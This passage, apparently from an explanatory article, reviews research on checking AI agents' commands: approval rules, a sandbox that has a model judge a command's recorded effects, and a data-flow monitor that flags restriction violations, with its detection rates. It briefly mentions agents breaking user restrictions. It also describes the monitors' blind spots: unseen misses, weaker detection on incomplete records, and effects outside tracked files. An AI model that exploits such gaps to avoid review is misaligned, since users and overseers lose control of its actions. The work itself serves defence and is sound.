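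Permanent rules and text-based screening share the weakness of judging a command by its wording. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. Depending on the contents of a separate file in the project, the command could remove only the build files, or it could remove the source code and the project's history. If a user approved the command with "don't ask again" and a colleague later edited that file, the rule would still match.

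An alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the working environment and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the environment to its earlier state. The command runs only once, so an approved result can't differ from the one the model examined.

The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each paired with a harmless version that looked the same from outside. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without the record of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

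With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, compared with 71.6% when there was no approval step. However, the test used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed environment, so it blocks network access during the trial run, which means an agent couldn't use it to try out a bank transfer.

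### Showing a person the consequences

The requests that still reach a person could describe effects too. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who caught unsafe actions most often saw requests that contained the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action as recorded by software rather than as described by the agent, one sentence on the combined effect, and links to the evidence. In the earlier example of the auditor's file, the reviewer might read in the sentence on the effect that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, and could see from the restriction that the user had allowed only totals.

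These requests take longer to read, but a company that sends fewer of them can afford that. At the median speeds in the experiment, 100 bare requests would take about 27 minutes. If a sandbox removed 84 of them, the other 16 would take about nine minutes even in the longer form. (They might well be the harder ones, and so take more time than this.)

The sentence about consequences needs a reliable source, because a wrong sentence could mislead a reviewer who trusts it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. They tested it on 120 actions that broke a restriction and 120 that didn't. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven, and marked six as having too little evidence to judge. It wrongly flagged five of the permitted actions and couldn't judge two.

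They suggest blocking the flagged actions automatically and sending a person only the ones the monitor can't judge. In this test, the person would have received eight requests out of 240, each with a note of what was missing. The seven missed violations would have gone through without anyone seeing them.

The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%. When it then blocked everything it couldn't judge, the share of legitimate tasks that agents finished fell to 76.7%.

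Even with a complete record, the monitor follows only the agent's actions and the files it handles. It wouldn't detect the compliance team's block on the vendor unless someone connected the monitor to the vendor records.
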